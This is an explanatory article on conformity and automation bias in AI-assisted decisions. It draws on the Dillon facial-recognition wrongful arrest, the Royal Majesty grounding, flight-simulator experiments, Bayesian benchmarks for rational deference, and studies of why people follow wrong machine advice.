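# Conformity bias in human-AI decision support: how people come to follow weak signals and ignore anomalies

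## What is conformity bias when people decide with an AI?

Conformity bias in AI-assisted decisions is the tendency to move one's judgement towards an AI system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Radiologists, police officers and bank clerks all work with such systems, and in most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. The bias can do harm by leading people to act on false alerts or to overlook real problems because no alert came.

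### A false match and a silent alarm

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. A police officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The sheriff's office ran pictures of about that quality through a facial recognition database of more than 38 million images, and a sergeant reported that Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, was "a 93% match on facial features". This account comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which opened Dillon's lawsuit against the police, so it gives one side's allegations rather than a court's findings.

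Much of the other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. He told the investigating officer by telephone that he had never visited the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced. A search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days either side of it. The manager picked Dillon out of six photographs, but the complaint argues that her choice only repeated the software's error, because the search had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect and the police had chosen the other five faces for their resemblance to Dillon. A judge signed the arrest warrant in August 2024, on an application that mentioned the match but left out the plate search and the telephone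 call. Dillon spent a night in jail. The authorities eventually dropped the charges, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) describes him as cleared.

According to the complaint, there are fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect facial recognition results. In a similar case, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in federal court in Kentucky over his arrest for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the fraud case once Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. Both police departments had written policies under which a match was only an investigative lead.

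The opposite failure put the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, on a shoal near Nantucket on the evening of 10 June 1995. The ship was using satellite navigation (GPS) and an autopilot, not AI, but few accidents show the pattern so clearly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the accident to an antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed and makes no allowance for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high, but none of the officers noticed. The autopilot could not detect the change, and over more than 34 hours wind and sea carried the ship about 17 miles off course.

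The officers had an alarm for bad position data, and the investigators thought the officers had come to rely on it instead of watching the instruments. The alarm sounded whenever the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the fault, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

Meanwhile, the second officer failed to sight a buoy that the ship should have passed, but told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, which ships in the proper lane cannot normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He could also have checked a second radio-navigation receiver, which gave the correct position when the crew looked at it after the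 grounding. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, along with poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

### Defining the terms

A *decision aid* is a system that gives a person an alert, score or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. A standard example is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a human reader. The ship's position display and alarm were also decision aids, but its autopilot did more because it steered the ship.

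Sometimes the person decides in name only. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the research lab of the French data protection authority, describes a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Bank employees formally decided on each loan, but by Barot's account they never contested the company's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that the score itself amounted to an automated decision.

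*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a decision aid and discount evidence that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error, both of which psychologists produced in flight-simulation experiments in the 1990s. A *commission error* is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as police did when they arrested Dillon. An *omission error* is missing an event because the aid did not flag it, as happened on the *Royal Majesty*. The missed event is often an *anomaly*, a case that departs from the usual pattern and needs attention. A malfunction of the aid is also an anomaly, and a particularly hard one to catch because the person has to notice it without the aid's help.

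The bias is one possible explanation of the errors, but neither opening case proves it. Dillon's complaint accuses the officer of deliberately withholding evidence from the judge, which would be misconduct rather than just a lapse of judgement, and the second officer knowingly gave his captain a false report. It is seldom possible to tell from a single incident whether bias or deliberate wrongdoing caused an error, so the question needs experiments.

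*Conformity*, a term from social psychology, means moving one's judgement towards another's. In *informational* conformity, people do this because the other seems better informed. For example, a junior doctor doubts her own reading of a scan when the software disagrees, because it has processed far more scans than she has. In *normative* conformity, people do it because disagreeing is uncomfortable. The doctor may fear her supervisor's disapproval rather than the software's, since she may have to explain a mistake she made by overriding the software but not one she made by following it.

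"Conformity bias" is not a standard term in research on how people use decision aids. It has a different meaning in research on cultural evolution, where it refers to a disposition to copy the majority. Barot describes participants who "conform to the system's outputs", but most studies use the terms automation bias or *overreliance*, which means following wrong advice.

The wider term still has some merit. Barot describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which doctors made diagnoses after receiving advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The more expert doctors rated advice with the AI label lower, yet the quality of the advice affected the quality of their diagnoses whichever label it carried. If that result is typical, some apparent deference to machines is a readiness to take advice from anyone, especially among people who have not yet formed a view. People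 also make the reverse mistake of rejecting correct advice. This *underreliance* has its own research literature, and Barot finds no uniform reaction to algorithms in either direction.

Conformity bias is a bias in the user. It is separate from bias inside the model, which is a systematic slant in the output that often comes from the training data. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease-screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak. Dengue was unusually common in those records, so the tool will later diagnose it too often and overlook influenza and colds. A user who checks each result against the symptoms may catch the slant. Even a model with no slant makes mistakes, and a user who defers to it will accept them.

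A model's bias and its user's bias can also reinforce each other. Von Felten and colleagues found this when 46 people used a tool of this kind to classify illnesses and neglected how rare dengue is. In Dillon's case, there is little sign that a known bias in the model was to blame. The complaint cites a 2012 study by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that found the Florida database less accurate for people of colour, women and adults aged eighteen to thirty. The suspect on the footage was a white man, and Dillon is fifty-two.

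### When the person and the aid disagree

To find out whether someone relies on an aid, a researcher has to know what that person would have decided without it. Researchers usually record a first judgement, show the advice, and then record the final decision. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues, which covers cases where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is correct, and sorts these cases into four outcomes.

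| First judgement | Advice | Person keeps the first judgement | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Correct | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Incorrect reliance on the AI, in this strict sense, means that the person had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the advice. This is also called *negative consultation*. Incorrect self-reliance is called underreliance.

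Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the table's upper row in which the person keeps their own answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the lower row in which the person switches to the aid's answer. Someone who always follows the aid scores 0 on self-reliance and 1 on AI reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Ideal use of the aid would score 1 on both, but this is difficult because the person must tell good advice from bad without knowing the answer.

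The calculation leaves out cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree. If a radiologist sees a tumour and the software then marks the same tumour, her final answer will probably be "tumour" whether she trusts the software, distrusts it or never looks at the screen.

Agreement with an AI can overstate how much a person relies on it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a radiologist and her software initially agree on 80 of 100 scans. Of the other 20, she is right on 12 and switches to the software's wrong answer on 3 of them. The software is right on the remaining 8, and she switches to its answer on 4. Her final answers match the software's on 87 scans, but 80 of those matches would have occurred without the software. Her relative self-reliance, the share of cases where she kept her own correct answer, is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Her relative AI reliance, the share where she adopted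 the software's correct answer, is 4 out of 8, or 50%, so if anything she relies on the software too little.

The same caution applies to the bank clerks in the SCHUFA case. An observer can't tell from a single approval whether a clerk judged the file independently or just followed the score. If a clerk never departs from the score over thousands of files, there is some reason to suspect conformity, because an independent judge would surely disagree with it now and then.

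The scheme has no cell for cases where the person and the aid are wrong in different ways, which can happen when there are more than two possible answers. It also assumes that the person made a first judgement. A reader who notices a shadow but dismisses it because the software did not mark it fits the table well enough, if the missing mark counts as wrong advice. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* do not fit, because they never worked out the ship's position independently and so had no first judgement to abandon.

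Researchers who have no record of each person's first judgement can compare groups instead. In a psychiatric study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), which Barot summarises, clinicians who received a wrong treatment recommendation made worse choices than clinicians who received none. This shows that the recommendations influenced the group, but not which clinicians changed their minds.

### What an alert is worth

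Whether someone has given an aid too much weight depends on how much weight it deserves. For a simple alert, this can be calculated from three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the aid flags, *specificity* is the share of non-events that it does not flag, and the *base rate* is the share of all cases examined in which the event occurs.

In von Felten and colleagues' breast cancer screening example, an aid has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the base rate is 1%. Among 1,000 cases, there are 10 real events, and the aid flags 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 non-events.

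| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alerts are real, or about 7.5%. The aid handles most events and most non-events correctly, but false alerts outnumber real ones because non-events outnumber events by 99 to 1. With a base rate of 10%, the same aid would be right in 80 of 170 alerts, or 47%. Von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians tend to mistake the sensitivity for the probability that an alert is real, which here would mean believing that probability is 80%. This is *base rate neglect*, and it can lead people to overrate an alert even if they don't especially defer to machines.

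The *likelihood ratio* puts the strength of the alert itself into one figure. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. This aid gives an alert in 80% of real events and in 10% of non-events, so the likelihood ratio of an alert is 80 divided by 10, or 8. To use it, one multiplies the odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

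The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 8 to 99, which is again 8 cases in 107. Silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22. It lowers the probability of a real event from 1% to about 0.2%, which is reassuring, but 2 of the 10 real events are still among the silent cases.

An alert from this aid is therefore a *weak signal*, evidence that raises the probability of an event only a little. The alert multiplies the odds by eight, but the event remains improbable. Dillon's 93% cannot be used in such a calculation because it was a similarity score, which measures how closely two images match by the software's own criteria. As the complaint points out, such a score does not give the probability that both images show the same person.

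Whether to act on a 7.5% chance depends on the person's *criterion*, the amount of evidence they require before calling something an event. A sensible criterion varies with what is at stake. Calling a patient back for a second scan at 7.5% may be reasonable, because the scan is a small burden compared with a missed cancer, but operating on her at 7.5% would not be.

If a decision requires the event to be at least as likely as not, a base rate of 1% means the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of at least 99. The alert has a ratio of 8, so the other evidence needs a combined ratio of just over 12. A person can go wrong by treating the alert as much stronger than it is, or by lowering the criterion once an alert appears. Both errors look the same to an observer, because in each case the person acts on an alert without enough evidence. An investigator who treats a match as a lead uses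 a low criterion for making a telephone call but keeps a high one for making an arrest.

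## How was automation bias first demonstrated?

Psychologists first demonstrated automation bias in flight simulators during the 1990s. They gave people a decision aid that was usually right, made it fail a few times, and recorded what the people did. The idea behind these experiments came partly from earlier work in chemical plants and power stations, where engineers had learned that an automated process still needs somebody to look after it.

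### The job left for the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, is the classic statement of the problem. Designers automate a plant partly because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automatic system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

Earlier experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring has to be left to an alarm. But then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator will not closely monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. Plants often made operators keep a written log to deal with this, which she thought unreliable because people can copy numbers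 without noticing what they are.

Even an alert operator would struggle to check the computer. A company installs one because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so nobody can work through its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company thought inadequate when it bought the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. A controller can also hide a fault by correcting for a drifting variable until it can no longer compensate. This is one reason she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but the satellite receiver on the *Royal Majesty* failed almost silently.

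Bainbridge reasoned from other people's research and reported no experiment of her own, so her paper gives no figure for how often operators miss failures.

### Steady and unsteady automation

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well once they have come to rely on it. *Complacency* means watching an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

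The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. Both groups had the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap. The constant group included people whose routine had low reliability, which suggests that predictability matters as well as high reliability.

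When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the monitoring task, the participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This complicates Bainbridge's argument that operators fail because watching is tedious, since these participants failed only when other work competed for their attention. The result does not refute her point about vigilance, though, because half an hour in a laboratory is a much easier test than a night shift.

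### The same events with and without an aid

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people would have caught the missed events if they had never had an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of studies, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

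The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The control group's low miss rate shows that the events were easy to see and that ordinary inattention on a dull task doesn't explain the omission errors. The aid's presence must therefore have made people less likely to notice the events.

On the six wrong instructions, the students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors, or 65%. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. The control group has no matching figure because it received no advice. The errors are instead judged against the gauges and map, which were on the same screen and which the students knew to be accurate.

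The aid still helped overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The last figure, for the unaided group on wrong instructions, is inferred from that group's total and other scores.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
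| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid gained about eleven correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it was wrong. On average, each failure lost them roughly four times as many correct responses as each correct announcement gained. At that ratio, the aid would have stopped being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate assumes that all events are equally important, which suits a button-pressing task better than a cockpit, and that people would not grow warier of a worse aid.

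The students underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% on average when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid did not seem to lighten their work. Both groups rated the task as equally hard and reported equal effort, and their joystick tracking did not differ significantly.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would catch the errors. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with an imperfect aid. One member of each pair flew while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made no fewer errors than individuals. Across the study, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Two people watching the same screen with the same aid evidently did not check it independently, although the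 multiplication may have taken some of the second person's attention.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

The students had only ten minutes of full practice, and no lives depended on them. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

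Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. But on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The evidence of error here is that the pilots broke their own rule, not a comparison with a control group. They said they would need the message plus some confirmation to shut down an engine, but in the simulator they acted on the message alone. By requiring confirmation, they had themselves rejected the argument that an unconfirmed warning justifies a shutdown because an engine fire may be catastrophic. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. This difference makes it less likely that a general fear of fire explains the shutdowns.

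When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, Mosier and colleagues found that many "remembered" cues they would have expected to see but which had not been there. This suggests that some of them had filled in the other signs of a fire from the message. Asking pilots whether they verified a warning is therefore an unreliable way to find out, because a pilot who falsely recalls a confirming temperature reading believes that he checked.

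The researchers also made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The team found this pattern only in an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

### Where attention goes

By 2010, there were separate bodies of research on complacency in monitoring and automation bias in decisions. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two together in a review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), and argued that both complacency and bias come largely from how people allocate attention.

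Their account is roughly that a person with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them. If an aid handles one task well, checking it usually turns up nothing, so the person checks less and spends the time on tasks the aid doesn't handle. Since the aid is mostly right, nothing bad follows and the habit strengthens. Then the aid fails, and the person makes an omission or commission error without having properly taken in the available evidence.

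People can look at a gauge without processing what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey also counted this as a failure of attention, and Bainbridge gave an early description of it in operators who copied numbers into a log. The attention account fits the 1993 result well, since monitoring suffered only when people had competing tasks. It also explains why professionals are susceptible, because experience with a good aid gives them more reason to look elsewhere.

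The pilots' shutdowns are harder to explain. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. They regard the weak form as close to complacency. Attention explains the weak form, but not why someone would follow the aid after seeing and understanding the contrary evidence. Button presses alone do not show which form occurred, and neither do the pilots' reports, because some pilots remembered evidence that did not exist.

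### Why a better aid can let more failures through

If people check an aid less as it improves, an improvement can increase the number of failures nobody catches. That number is the aid's total number of failures multiplied by the share the person misses.

In a hypothetical example, an aid fails to flag 100 events in a year. Its user has learned to expect lapses, so she checks often and misses only 20 of those events. The manufacturer then improves the aid so that it fails to flag only 40 events a year, but the user now checks so rarely that she misses 25 of them. The aid's failures have fallen by a factor of 2.5, but her miss rate has risen from 20% to 62.5%, a factor of just over three, so more events go unnoticed. The number of unnoticed events rises whenever the user's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the aid's failure rate shrinks.

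This may or may not happen with a particular aid, depending on how sharply its users cut back their checking. Skitka's students did better overall with an aid than without one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so seldom have to intervene. She advised against making a computer fail more often just to keep people alert, since they would then stop trusting it. Showing people failures during training is a milder way to keep them alert.

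### How large the effect is, and what checking costs

Outside aviation, the best-known estimate comes from a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. They pooled studies of clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals on diagnosis or treatment. Wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% relative to no advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. For example, if clinicians made mistakes in 40% of cases without advice, wrong advice would increase that to about 50%.

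This clinical figure is much smaller than the one from the flight simulator, where students with the aid missed about fourteen times as many unannounced events as students without it. Much of the difference probably comes from how often people made errors without the aid. Almost anyone can see a needle in a red zone, so unaided errors were close to zero and a modest number of extra misses produced a very large ratio. People often get clinical cases wrong unaided, which leaves less room for the ratio to grow. The clinical figure is also an average over different tasks and kinds of software, so it should not be treated as a constant for how much people defer to machines.

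In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Most human-factors researchers had held that the bias appears only when people juggle several tasks, as the 1993 experiment seemed to show. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was laborious to check. People can see at a glance whether a gauge is in the red, but checking a diagnosis can mean going through the symptoms, history and test results again, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

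People can run short of attention because their workload is heavy or because the advice takes a lot of thought to verify. This can't fully explain the bias, because Skitka's students could have checked the gauges with a glance and still followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although they were also following a moving target. Lyell and Coiera also complained that few studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition, so there is better evidence that the bias occurs than of how much each cause contributes to it.

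### From scripted aids to present AI

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the concept to AI and warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The flight experiments are good reason to take this warning seriously, because they show that adding an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise see. The attention account doesn't depend on how the aid produces its output, so it could apply to AI as well.

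The error rates do not transfer so easily to present AI systems. The aids in the simulators issued short, scripted messages, and the experimenters chose how often the messages would be wrong. Present systems can give reasons and answer questions, which might help a user spot a mistake or might make the mistake more persuasive. Experiments with an aid that only announces that a gauge is in the red cannot show which happens, and only tests with current systems can establish how often people follow those systems' errors.

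Skitka's students also had gauges that they knew to be perfectly reliable, a check that most users of AI lack. This made the experiment a clean demonstration, because following the aid against the gauges was plainly a mistake. A radiologist who disagrees with her software has no such check, and deferring to the software may be reasonable if it is usually more accurate than she is. It is also harder for her to follow how the software reaches its answer. Bainbridge had recommended that when an operator must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Engineers could do that with a rule-based controller, but they have no comparable way to make a large neural network's calculations understandable to its user.

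## Why do people side with the machine?

Some deference to a decision aid is rational, because a good aid's output is evidence like any other. To call deference a bias, we need a benchmark for how far a sensible person would follow the aid. Psychologists have several explanations for why people follow aids further than that. Experiments have tested each explanation, though some of the tests are much cleaner than others.

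### How much deference is rational

The breast cancer example gives a benchmark. If a radiologist calls a shadow a cancer only when cancer is at least as likely as not, her own reading of the scan needs a likelihood ratio of about 12 after an alert. Without an alert, the odds of cancer are 2 to 891, so her reading needs a likelihood ratio of 891 ÷ 2, or about 446. Her own evidence should therefore be 36 times stronger without an alert than with one.

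The figure of 36 is the likelihood ratio of an alert divided by that of silence (8 ÷ 0.22), so it doesn't depend on the base rate or the stakes. If she thinks a missed cancer is 50 times worse than a needless second scan, both requirements fall by a factor of 50, to about 0.25 and 9. She should then order the scan after an alert unless her own reading points away from cancer by more than four to one, and after silence only if her reading points towards cancer by about nine to one. Two patients with identical shadows can therefore rightly get different treatment if the software marks only one of them.

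Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people use a criterion that depends on the aid's output, and called this the *contingent criterion model*. It belongs to signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a comparison between noisy evidence and a criterion. As Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, explain, the ideal criterion when both kinds of mistake are equally costly is

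criterion after an output = (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the probability of a real event given that output. For the example aid, p is 8/107 after an alert and 2/893 after silence, which gives the same 12 and 446.

A skilled person has to adjust less to meet this standard, because a small difference in what she sees changes the likelihood ratio a lot. Her skill can be measured as d′, the distance between the average strength of evidence for events and for non-events, in standard deviations. By the formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the study *Leaving money on the table* (2025), the gap between her two criteria should be the natural logarithm of 36, divided by d′. That is 3.6 standard deviations for someone with a d′ of 1, and 1.2 for a d′ of 3.

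This holds only if the radiologist's evidence and the aid's errors are independent. She must be no more likely to misread a healthy patient's scan when the software has wrongly flagged it, and no more likely to miss a cancer when the software has missed it. If both tend to mistake folds of tissue for tumours, her agreement with the alert adds little, and anyone who multiplies the two likelihood ratios will be too confident. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the operator and the alarm as partly correlated channels. They found that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best one for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors.

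People usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the ideal. Bartlett and McCarley asked volunteers whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the two least efficient of seven strategies for combining two opinions. *Leaving money on the table* describes a similar experiment with 127 people, who fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest.

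People can underuse an aid overall, as those averages suggest, and still follow it blindly some of the time. In *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), the model that best fitted people's choices was a mixture in which they shifted their criterion too little on some trials and simply adopted the aid's answer on others.

### Saving effort

The simplest explanation for blind following is that checking takes work. Suppose an aid is wrong in one case out of 20, a check catches half of its errors, and each error takes an hour to fix. A check then saves a minute and a half on average, so a five-minute check is not worth doing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as this kind of choice. They found that people valued an AI's explanations more on harder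 tasks, where the explanations saved them more work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly varied how much work it took to correct an AI. They showed 2,784 crowd-workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that had supposedly come from an AI. All participants could mark the figure as wrong, but half had to type in the right one when they did. This half marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more false ones.

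People who had to supply a correction also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, against 66% for people who did not have to supply one, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics. The extra work therefore made people agree more often with good and bad suggestions alike. Only disagreeing took extra work, since everybody had to read the same table to find out whether the figure was right.

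Participants in this experiment caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the accounting rules. Many may have checked the second kind carefully and still seen nothing wrong, so laziness is a poor explanation for some of the errors.

### Anchoring

An *anchor* is information that a person sees early and that pulls their later judgements towards it, even if it is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. When a decision aid's answer is the anchor, a person may work hard at the decision and still go wrong, because they start from that answer and adjust too little.

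Researchers often measure the pull of advice on a numerical estimate with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, she has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate. The weight she gave its advice is therefore 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted the AI's estimate.

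In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 trained pathology experts. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. It counted for more when the experts were short of time, but still slightly less than their own estimate.

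Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring, but they also report that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for honest, independent advice. People typically give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3. The effect of time pressure can also be explained without bias, since the experts did worse under time pressure when they worked alone and so had reason to rely on the AI more. Equal weighting becomes a mistake when the AI is clearly less accurate than the expert or makes similar errors.

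Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for a change in the criterion itself. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, a puzzle with deliberately misleading clues. Participants who received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to accept a theme than participants with no AI. Those who could explore the AI's evidence but received no recommendation had about the same criterion as the unaided group, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

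Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. A lower criterion means more false acceptances and fewer misses, which is undesirable in a police investigation but possibly desirable in cancer screening. Unaided participants had been very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations made them somewhat less reluctant. Benk and Miller also report that expertise gave no protection, but their participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about the task, so the result may not apply to professionals.

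### Authority

People may also follow an aid because they regard it as a better judge than themselves. Researchers can test this by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which participants saw another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

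*What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020) found the same tendency among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were more easily misled by advice attributed to an AI than by advice attributed to a crowd of people. But in Gaube's experiment, the label had little effect on how far the doctors followed advice. The label seems to matter most to people who know little about the task or about AI.

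People side with the machine more because they presume it is competent than because it has any official standing. In *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, Zhong (2024) gave some advisers a formal position of authority and found that this alone did not significantly change people's decisions, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Giving an adviser the power to punish participants did make decisions worse, and humans and AIs with that power had a similar degree of influence.

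*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes earlier work in which Skitka and her colleagues asked people whether they thought computers made better decisions than humans. This belief strongly predicted who would follow a computer against evidence that was all in plain view. When the evidence took effort to find, the belief mattered much less than how vigilant people were. Authority and effort may therefore explain different cases, with authority more important where checking is easy.

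### Discomfort at disagreeing

The cleanest way to separate these motives is to use a task so easy that nobody needs help. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers classified simple images that they could classify perfectly on their own. A substantial percentage still followed the AI when it was wrong. An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), which covered three studies with 1,085 workers, found that they did so in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. The workers also followed the AI more often than identical advice from humans.

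A worker who can see what is in the picture doesn't need the AI's knowledge and saves almost no effort by not checking. Liel and Zalmanson therefore proposed a normative explanation, in which people feel pressure to agree because their workplace or society treats the algorithm as legitimate. They measured how uncomfortable participants felt about disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the conformity. This mediation analysis can't establish causation, because doubting their own eyes may well make people both feel uncomfortable and comply. Crowd-workers also depend on their clients' approval, so some may have agreed because they guessed that the client wanted the AI's answer.

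Conformity fell when the workers believed that their decisions had a large real-world impact. That fits the discomfort explanation, because people tolerate more awkwardness when more is at stake, but it fits the effort explanation equally well. It also raises the hope that deference would disappear in serious work.

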